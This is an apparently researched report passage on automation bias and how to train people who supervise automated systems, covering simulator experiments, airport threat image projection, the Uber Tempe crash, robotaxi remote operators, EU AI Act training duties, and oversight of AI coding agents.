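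All the students then ran the spacecraft for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Had experienced missed alarms | Had only a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid showed no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
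| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to 2 people out of 11 and 8 out of 10. The groups were small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first one to watch for themselves. At work, the first missed alarm may cause an accident, so there is good reason to let people experience one in a simulator.

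Practicing with missed alarms did not help students reject the wrong diagnosis. Both groups had opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings when checking earlier diagnoses. The few students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent, while those who accepted it had opened 49 percent.

The students had learned an accurate lesson from their training, although the result looks disappointing. The aid had missed two faults in ten and never given a wrong diagnosis, so they had reason to distrust its alarms and trust its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues regard this ability to judge each function separately as desirable. The danger comes from training that leaves out a kind of failure that later occurs, and they recommend that trainees experience failures of every function.

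### One failure and two hours of good advice

Reichenbach and colleagues examined how long the effect of a failure lasts. Their 88 participants, again engineering students, had passed a test of managing faults by hand. The experimenters told all of them that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either five correct diagnoses in half an hour or 20 in two hours before giving a wrong one, and the experimenters counted how many people followed that wrong diagnosis.

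| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed it | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 followed it | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20 percent of the people who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the wrong advice, compared with 4.5 percent of those who had. The early failure reduced people's trust in the aid, and that trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But people who had experienced the failure kept checking even as their trust returned, opening 97 percent of the relevant readings throughout the two hours, compared with 92 percent for the others.

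From this, Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that a failure changes behaviour for longer than it changes trust. Their checking data support this, but the error counts support it less well. Nearly all the difference in errors comes from the people tested after half an hour. After two hours, two people in one group made the error and three in the other. That is no evidence of protection, but the groups were too small to show that the protection had gone.

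The experimenters stopped the simulation right after the final diagnosis and asked people what they had seen. Of the 11 who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the relevant readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly recall them. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower. Only one person knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

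Reichenbach and colleagues call the four people's error "looking-but-not-seeing". Trainers can easily miss it, because a trainee can carry out every step of a check without taking in the result, and an instructor who watched only the steps would pass the trainee. Asking trainees to report what a reading shows would expose the error, as the experimenters' questions did.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments on the same themes, but one of them appears to be this study again, so it should not count as an independent replication. The Berlin results all come from one laboratory, and the two follow-up experiments used versions of the same simulation, with paid students as participants.

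### Instructions, second crew members and accountability

Telling people to check the machine, or adding a colleague, would cost employers less than building failures into training. The psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier and NASA, tested both approaches. In *Automation*, she first measured the size of the problem with 80 students, who steered a simulated aircraft while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events needing a response. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

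Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students working without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Training that made people ignore the aid would have removed this advantage.

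In the next experiment, 144 students did the same task with the aid, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. Skitka gave them different instructions and showed half of them the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions.

| Remedy | Following wrong instructions | Missing unannounced events |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about both kinds of error and how to avoid them | Fewer errors | No effect |
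| Telling people they must verify | No significant effect | No effect |
| Showing "Verify" on the screen | No effect | No effect |
| Adding a second crew member | No effect | No effect |

The lesson about errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions that people followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six. That is a useful improvement for a few minutes of explanation, but people still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The lesson also included advice to monitor the system even when the aid was silent, but people missed unannounced events as often as before, probably because it is easier to remember to doubt an instruction than to keep checking without a prompt.

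The result for pairs is more surprising. Across the whole experiment, people followed about 54 percent of the wrong instructions. If two people each did so independently, and either could stop the error, both would go wrong much less often:

0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 0.29, or fewer than two wrong instructions in six

Pairs did no better than individuals, so the second person was not an independent check. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had to work through 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about a colleague whose only job is to check, but it resembles many real control rooms and cockpits, where the second person has other duties. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) later reported the same findings in an aviation psychology journal.

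Accountability seemed a promising remedy, because students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested it with airline pilots in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable, so this does not show that an employer can create the feeling.

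However, in a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, as showing that accountability can improve performance. Professional pilots are already accountable for their mistakes, so making them accountable to an experimenter as well may have added little.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that simple practice does not overcome complacency. It also stated that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects experts and teams as well as novices and individuals. The experiments support the claim about training if "prevented" means eliminated, since some people still followed wrong advice after every remedy. But both Skitka's lesson and the early failure in Berlin reduced errors, so the claim is too strong if it means that training makes no difference.

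### False weapons in real bags

Airport security screeners face an extreme form of the problem. They search X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives, but most will almost never see a real bomb. People find rare targets harder to detect, as the research on vigilance also showed. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag.

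The screener presses a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. If so, the false item disappears and the screener examines the bag again; otherwise, colleagues search the bag. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, by Hofer and Schwaninger, explains that a screener who overlooks a planted item also gets a message after a set time. The system records each hit and miss, and European rules require extra training for anyone whose score is too low. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

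*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screeners' scores on planted items reflect their ability to detect real ones. The study analysed 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Airports usually plant items in 1 to 4 percent of bags, and this one planted them in 2.9 percent. The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners' scores on planted items predicted how well they did in the covert tests. A 2017 study had found a moderate correlation between the two kinds of score in one set of data and none in another.

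A score also has to reflect skill more than luck, because some planted items are much easier to see than others. Statisticians express this as reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from real differences between the people. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted items gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough division into stronger and weaker screeners. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions that affect someone's job. The standard formula for lengthening a test, which fitted their data, gives the number of items needed to reach 0.9:

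100 × (0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 386 items

Screeners at this airport saw more than 400 items a year on average, so a full year's score could support such a decision, but a month's could not. The items also have to be hard enough that screeners catch no more than about 90 percent of them. Otherwise, the scores bunch together and the ranking depends on chance.

The planted images do not always look real. A bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, asked 83 screeners to examine images from their own airport, and found such flaws in about one image in six. Odd angles made the planted item easier to detect, but impossible positions made no significant difference. The researchers estimated that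 removing the odd angles would raise the share of planted items that screeners missed only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. The flaws were much more common among loose items in a tray than in packed bags, so airports could avoid many of them by choosing where to plant items.

A more serious weakness is that the usual score counts hits and ignores false alarms, so a screener who flags every doubtful shape will score well even though this delays the queue. Systems that show whole stored images, including images of harmless bags, can also measure false alarms.

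Airports also have to use the results. GAO (2016) found that US airports had not sent complete results to the national database in any of the years it examined, partly because of incompatible software. This limited what the Transportation Security Administration could learn for its training. The agency later acted on GAO's recommendation to collect complete results.

None of these studies compared similar airports with and without planted items. They are good evidence that planting measures skill, but they do not show how much planting improves detection of real weapons.

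### Two planted faults a day

The same method could work wherever people check a machine's decisions one by one. Suppose an operator reviews 200 decisions a day, and one in 1,000 is wrong:

200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2 real faults a day, or one every five working days

If the employer plants two faults a day, the operator meets 2.2 a day instead of 0.2, which is 11 times as many. Two in 200 is 1 percent, the lower end of what airports use. At that rate the employer would collect 100 results in ten working weeks and 386 in about nine months. With real faults alone, collecting 100 would take nearly two years, and the employer would not know about the faults the operator missed.

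The cost depends largely on false alarms. Imagine that planting makes the operator more alert, so that he or she catches 85 percent of real faults instead of 60 percent. Imagine too that suspicion rises, and the operator wrongly rejects 3 percent of correct decisions instead of 1 percent. These figures are invented. Over four working weeks, or 20 days, the effects are:

Extra real faults caught: 4 × 0.25 = 1

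Extra false alarms: 20 × 200 × 0.02 = 80

Whether catching one fault justifies 80 false alarms depends on the work. At an airport, a false alarm means a bag search and a few minutes' delay. A Patriot crew that wrongly rejected a correct warning could let a missile through. Neither the Berlin follow-up studies nor Skitka's crew experiment reported how often trained people rejected correct advice, which is the most important figure for this judgment. The Berlin students who checked more did not take measurably longer, which suggests that more checking need not add much time.

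Planting faults can also teach operators to expect tests. In this example, ten of every 11 faults are tests, and an operator who knows this may treat a real fault as another exercise. Airports avoid this problem by requiring screeners to respond before they learn whether an item was real. They can also remove a false weapon without harm. An employer could not safely plant a false fault in a reactor's cooling system or a missile's targeting data during live operation. The employer would have to use a simulator, where people expect trouble.

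### How long the benefit lasts and how far it reaches

In both Berlin follow-up studies, the final test came within hours of the failure, so the results do not show whether a yearly session would keep people checking all year. The habit of checking survived two hours of correct advice, which is encouraging, but an operator may wait months or years for a fault. Airports avoid this problem by planting test items continually. Where planting them is safe, that is probably the better course, because it does not depend on operators remembering a lesson.

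Such training transfers less well to other kinds of failure. Experiencing wrong diagnoses did not make people look for missed alarms, and experiencing missed alarms did not make them question diagnoses. Skitka's lesson covered both kinds of error but changed only one. A Patriot crew that had practised finding targets the computer missed would not necessarily have become more sceptical of a false missile symbol, so it would have needed practice with both.

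These experiments did not test faults of a wholly unfamiliar kind. The covert tests at the airport used real objects instead of stored images. They showed that good screeners do well at both, but not that practice with one improves performance on the other. The closest evidence is that the Dutch airline pilots handled a new control problem better after half an hour of varied, unpredictable practice. An employer can apply this by changing the planted faults often and drawing them from every function of the machine. Screeners' image libraries do change, but the guaranteed minimum at Buser's airport was 10 percent a year, slow enough for an experienced screener to learn many of the pictures.

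## Test drivers and remote staff for self-driving cars

Companies that develop self-driving cars pay test drivers to sit behind the wheel and take over if the software makes a mistake. As the software improves, drivers spend more of their time waiting. Airport screeners have planted weapons to find, but a test driver may repeat a route dozens of times without having to prevent a crash. In March 2018, a test driver for Uber was looking down until about a second before her car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona.

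### What the software detected

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. Its investigators had the car's data and video from inside and outside the vehicle.

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, was travelling at about 44 mph.

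| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It reclassifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
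| 0.02 | The test driver turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The test driver was supposed to act during that second, but the car did not alert her when it started. If the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the car would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

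The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one of two conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

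### Where the driver was looking

The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, during the previous lap on the road where the crash happened. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

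Records showed that Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on a company phone on her knee, which still meant she was not watching the road.

### Thorough training and little supervision

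Poor instruction does not explain the crash. Uber chose test drivers who were at least 21 and had few recent traffic violations, and trained them for at least three weeks. They learned the company's rules, including a ban on phones, and the software's limitations. They practised on a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, and they learned to watch for jaywalkers, a hazard the software's designers had left out. After a written test and a driving test, they spent a week on local roads with a mentor. By the time of the crash, Vasquez had finished this training and then completed the Tempe route 73 times with the software driving.

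Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made recording easier, so Uber gave both tasks to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two people.

The NTSB found that the change gave the driver more to do and removed a safeguard. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member with other duties did not reduce errors, so a colleague busy with a laptop might not have spotted Herzberg either. But a colleague would probably have noticed the driver watching a television show, and few people would start watching one with a colleague beside them.

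Managers could also have noticed, because each car had a camera facing the driver, but they seldom checked the video, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 drivers who had broken its rule on phone use. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash.

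A very brief check could have been enough. If a driver looks down 34 percent of the time, the chance that ten randomly chosen frames all miss it is:

0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.016, or less than 2 percent

This assumes that she behaved the same way on earlier shifts, which the investigation did not establish.

### Driver and company

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

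Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that once Uber had left her alone in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when", LAist reported.

Investigators called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. Research on vigilance suggests that some loss of attention is predictable, but she chose to stream a show and knew the rule against it. Uber also knew that 18 other drivers had broken that rule, so it had good reason to expect more violations and check for them. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that people hold supervising drivers responsible even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Vasquez probably could have avoided hers, but an employer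 that relies on perfect attention still bears much of the responsibility when attention lapses.

Uber stopped testing after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, and added training in emergency manoeuvres, distraction and communication between the two crew members. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and set up a separate safety department.

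These changes addressed most of the failings the NTSB had found. There was little evidence of how well the changes worked, because by late 2019 Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph.

### Eyes on the road are not enough

A camera can make drivers look at the road, but they may still not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this with Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. Each participant spent 30 minutes supervising a car that followed another vehicle and drove almost faultlessly. The vehicle in front then swerved round a garbage bag or an inflatable car, leaving the participant about three seconds to avoid the object. For 76 of the participants, the automation did nothing, so they had to steer or brake themselves.

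| Instruction | Hands | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Written manual | Free | 5 of 16 |
| Half-hour class | Free | 7 of 30 |
| Half-hour class | Required on the wheel | 9 of 30 |

The class explained that the car did not detect objects in the road, and a video showed what to do. Reminders kept participants' eyes on the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 participants (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Of the 16 who crashed after taking the class, 11 said they realised too late that they had to act. Several said they had trusted the car because it had driven so well.

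In a further analysis, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues found that only drivers who reported high trust had crashed. Those who crashed generally reacted later at every stage, and some never touched the wheel. But the researchers asked about trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced the answers.

The experiment shows that a driver can know the rule, see the hazard and still wait for the car to act. Half an hour of smooth driving influenced some participants more than the instruction did. But the experiment does not show that instruction is useless, because most participants avoided the obstacle and no group faced it without instruction. Some participants may also have assumed that the researchers would not let them come to harm.

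The 16 participants with the manual had also experienced a failure earlier in the drive, when the car drifted into the next lane, but five of them still hit the garbage bag. As in the Berlin experiments, experiencing one kind of failure did not reliably prepare people for another. Victor and colleagues did not test the most obvious improvement, which would be to have drivers practise avoiding obstacles that the car ignores.

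### Owners who become supervisors by software update

Many car owners now supervise automated driving in a similar way without three weeks of training, a mentor or a manager. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, accelerate and brake, but the owner must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla can change how these features behave through a software update, and no US law requires owners to pass a test on what the new version can and cannot do. Tesla at first limited early versions of Full Self-Driving to owners with good safety scores, but these were based on how they drove and didn't test whether they understood the system.

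The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to Tesla crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, reached a similar conclusion about Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It identified 13 fatal crashes to which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently contributed. In 211 crashes, a Tesla hit something in front of it when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

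NHTSA judged that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to fix this with a software update that added more warnings. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the update was enough.

More recent crash counts are hard to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a pseudonymous critic's newsletter, counted 950 crashes with deployed airbags in Tesla's driver-assistance reports for January to September 2026. It argued that crashes had risen faster than miles driven. But the count does not show who caused the crashes or whether the owners were watching.

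A compulsory lesson or test would at least correct owners who think the car can handle everything, but the Volvo results suggest that many would still react too late. Tesla could also restrict the features to roads where they work well, a measure that would not depend on what owners remember.

### From the passenger seat to a remote desk

Robotaxi companies are removing staff from their cars. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the ride. By August 2026 the cars appeared to be running without these monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In September Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, and NHTSA said it was evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s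 Cybercab rollout*).

Tesla said in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported. Even if there were no crashes at all, the record is short. With no events, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about three divided by the distance:

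3 ÷ 380,000 ≈ one crash per 127,000 miles

American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every half a million miles, so Tesla's figure cannot show that its cars were as safe as human drivers.

A car with nobody in the driver's seat may still depend on people elsewhere. In remote advice, the software keeps driving and requests help from a person, for example when a road is blocked. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, uses this method and says its cars remain in control and can reject the advice. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a video link.

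Remote driving is riskier when the connection is slow. If the video and the driver's commands are delayed by a total of a quarter of a second, a car travels almost four feet in that time at 10 mph and more than 16 feet at 45 mph. A remote adviser usually has longer, because the car can wait for an answer. But the adviser has to understand an unfamiliar scene without having watched it develop, and a wrong answer can send the car into danger.

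Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, found five crashes in federal filings that happened while Tesla's remote staff were in control. He pointed out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but companies file these reports about crashes, so successful takeovers would not appear. The filings therefore can't show how often remote driving goes wrong.

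Remote drivers and advisers need different training. Drivers need to practise handling a car with delayed video and without feeling it move. Advisers need practice in reading a scene quickly and recognising when the car's question doesn't fit the situation. Employers could also test advisers during ordinary shifts by inserting recorded scenes with known answers, as airports do with X-ray images to test baggage screeners.

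Remote operations need enough staff as well as skilled staff, because even a well-trained adviser cannot help a car while dozens of others are ahead of it in the queue. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars asked remote staff for confirmation at once. The answers came slowly, and cars blocked streets. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, July 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

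Legal training requirements vary by state. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make developers submit safety plans and to check how they would keep test drivers attentive. Such plans were voluntary at the time, and only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California. Arizona required no special training for test drivers.

California had stricter rules, which in 2025 required companies to train test drivers in the technology and its limits and to give them practice behind the wheel. Test drivers also needed a good driving record. Companies testing without anyone in the car had to train their remote operators too, but companies designed their own courses, and the state set no common exam.

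## Training people to supervise AI systems

Developers of self-driving cars mostly design their own courses for the people who supervise the cars. European and American rules require organisations that use other AI systems to train the people in charge of them, but also let the organisations decide what to teach. Researchers have only recently begun to test what such training achieves. Early results suggest that people who have taken a course on AI still miss many of its mistakes.

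### The European rules after July 2026

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them at work. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps diagnose disease. Military systems are exempt.

Three articles are relevant to training. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) softened Article 4 and postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording.

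| Article | Who must act | Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among staff | February 2025; current wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets overseers understand the system and notice when it goes wrong | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
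| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" | Same dates as Article 14 |

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required employers to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now only have to support the development of AI literacy and need not "guarantee any specific level" in any individual. Lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies.

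The duties for high-risk systems may also take years to reach some workplaces. The European Union exempts systems already in use when the rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

Article 26 also entitles overseers to "the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*), which matters because a trained person without time or authority can do little. Article 14 requires that a system's design help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). For most systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces on camera, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important because pairs in Skitka's flight simulator made as many errors as individuals when the second person was busy with other work.

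None of these articles sets a number of hours, a test, a pass mark or a date for refresher training. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers on the original Article 4, said that employers did not have to measure what staff knew or issue certificates, but that asking people to read the instructions might well be insufficient. *AI literacy*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, took a similar view but warned that a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it led to harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) promised separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do.

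These articles are vague because they cover both a recruiter reading ranked applications and a radiologist checking scans, and no single course or pass mark would suit both. But lawmakers could have required each employer to test its overseers on the system they use, as US rules do for nuclear plants.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the rule on awareness. It argues that the Act puts most of the responsibility on providers, although bias also depends on a system's design and the setting in which people use it. It also argues that authorities will find it hard to enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. Skitka's experiment gives another reason to doubt the rule, because students who had a lesson on automation bias made fewer errors but still made many.

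### The Pentagon's directive

The US military's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires the armed services to teach operators and commanders how a weapon's automation works and what its limits are in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. The services must review this training periodically and certify that operators have completed it. The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show the state of the system, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The January 2023 edition of the directive was still current in April 2026, according to a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

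These requirements address failings behind the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, when crews knew little about the errors their system could make and an order to prepare led to a launch. But the directive lets each service set the training hours, tests and standard, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training.

### Doctors who had taken the course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan that comes close to testing the sort of AI literacy that Article 4 encourages. The participants were 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what chatbots can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

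Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those given faulty advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, about 7 to 21).

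The average understates the harm, because half the cases contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the other three:

14 × 6 ÷ 3 = 28 percentage points

This is a large effect for people who had recently learned to question such advice. But every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results cannot show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The doctors also worked from cases on paper, without a patient to examine or a colleague to ask.

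A better test of training would compare three groups: doctors who took no course, doctors who took the course, and doctors who took the course and also practised on cases with planted errors. The Berlin experiments suggest that the third group would check more carefully, at least for the kinds of error they had seen in practice.

### Whether AI help erodes the skill needed to check it

Overseers can recognise a bad answer only if they know the work. Airline pilots keep some of their manual skills after years of using an autopilot but lose others. A study of Polish hospitals suggested that doctors could lose part of a skill within months.

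*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on live video of the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

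| Period | AI help | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

When doctors worked without the software, detection fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggested that people who get used to such help become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

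Critics pointed out that this was an observational study, so something else could have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled. The table shows a rise of 74 percent, from 795 to 1,382. Doctors who have less time or are more tired could miss more growths without having lost any skill. The patients may also have differed, and the study did not compare these centres with any that never adopted the software.

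The last row of the table gives the critics some support. Doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had before they started using it, although this kind of software raises detection in most trials. A heavier workload or a healthier group of patients would explain the low figures in both of the later rows. Loss of skill could also explain them if the software made up for only part of the loss, so the study justifies further research but does not settle the matter. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a growth. If the software did cause the decline, they may instead have begun to search less actively.

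People who learn a skill with AI help may never fully acquire it, as Bainbridge feared would happen to later recruits to process plants. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial for the AI company Anthropic, tested this with 52 software developers, mostly in junior posts. They were asked to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant.

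Developers who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others. They had finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. This is particularly bad for supervision, because debugging is much of what a person does when checking a machine's code.

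Developers' quiz scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task, or relied on the assistant more and more, generally scored below 40 percent. Those who asked for explanations, or asked questions about the underlying ideas, scored 65 percent or more. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored higher may have been more curious to begin with. The quiz also came straight after a short task, so it doesn't measure the effects of months of such work. Still, an employer could reasonably ask trainees to explain an assistant's code before using it, since this takes little effort.

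### Approvals and interruptions

Many developers now supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running tests and correcting what fails. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can approve each action or let the agent proceed and interrupt it when needed. This is the choice between being in the loop and being on the loop.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people used these options:

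| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which all actions are approved automatically | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work the agent does between a user's instruction and its next pause. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes.

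Experienced users approved fewer individual steps than new users but interrupted the agent more often. Part of the difference arises because new users who check each action beforehand have less reason to interrupt. Anthropic interpreted the pattern as a shift from approving each step to intervening when needed. That is plausible, but the figures do not show how many harmful actions either group missed. Experienced users may have learned when to intervene, or they may have become complacent about anything that looks normal.

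The agent also paused on its own to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These pauses are useful, but they only cover problems that the agent detects. A developer who waits for an agent's questions takes the same risk as the Berlin students who relied on an aid's alarms and had trouble when it failed to raise one.

Requiring a person to approve every step does not guarantee effective oversight. In a March 2026 post on Claude Code's "auto mode", Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of permission requests. Most of the requests may well have deserved approval, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But someone who approves more than nine requests in ten can easily stop reading them. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) relay the argument that a person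 who routinely approves everything provides no oversight, because the approval has become another step in the process.

### One person and many agents

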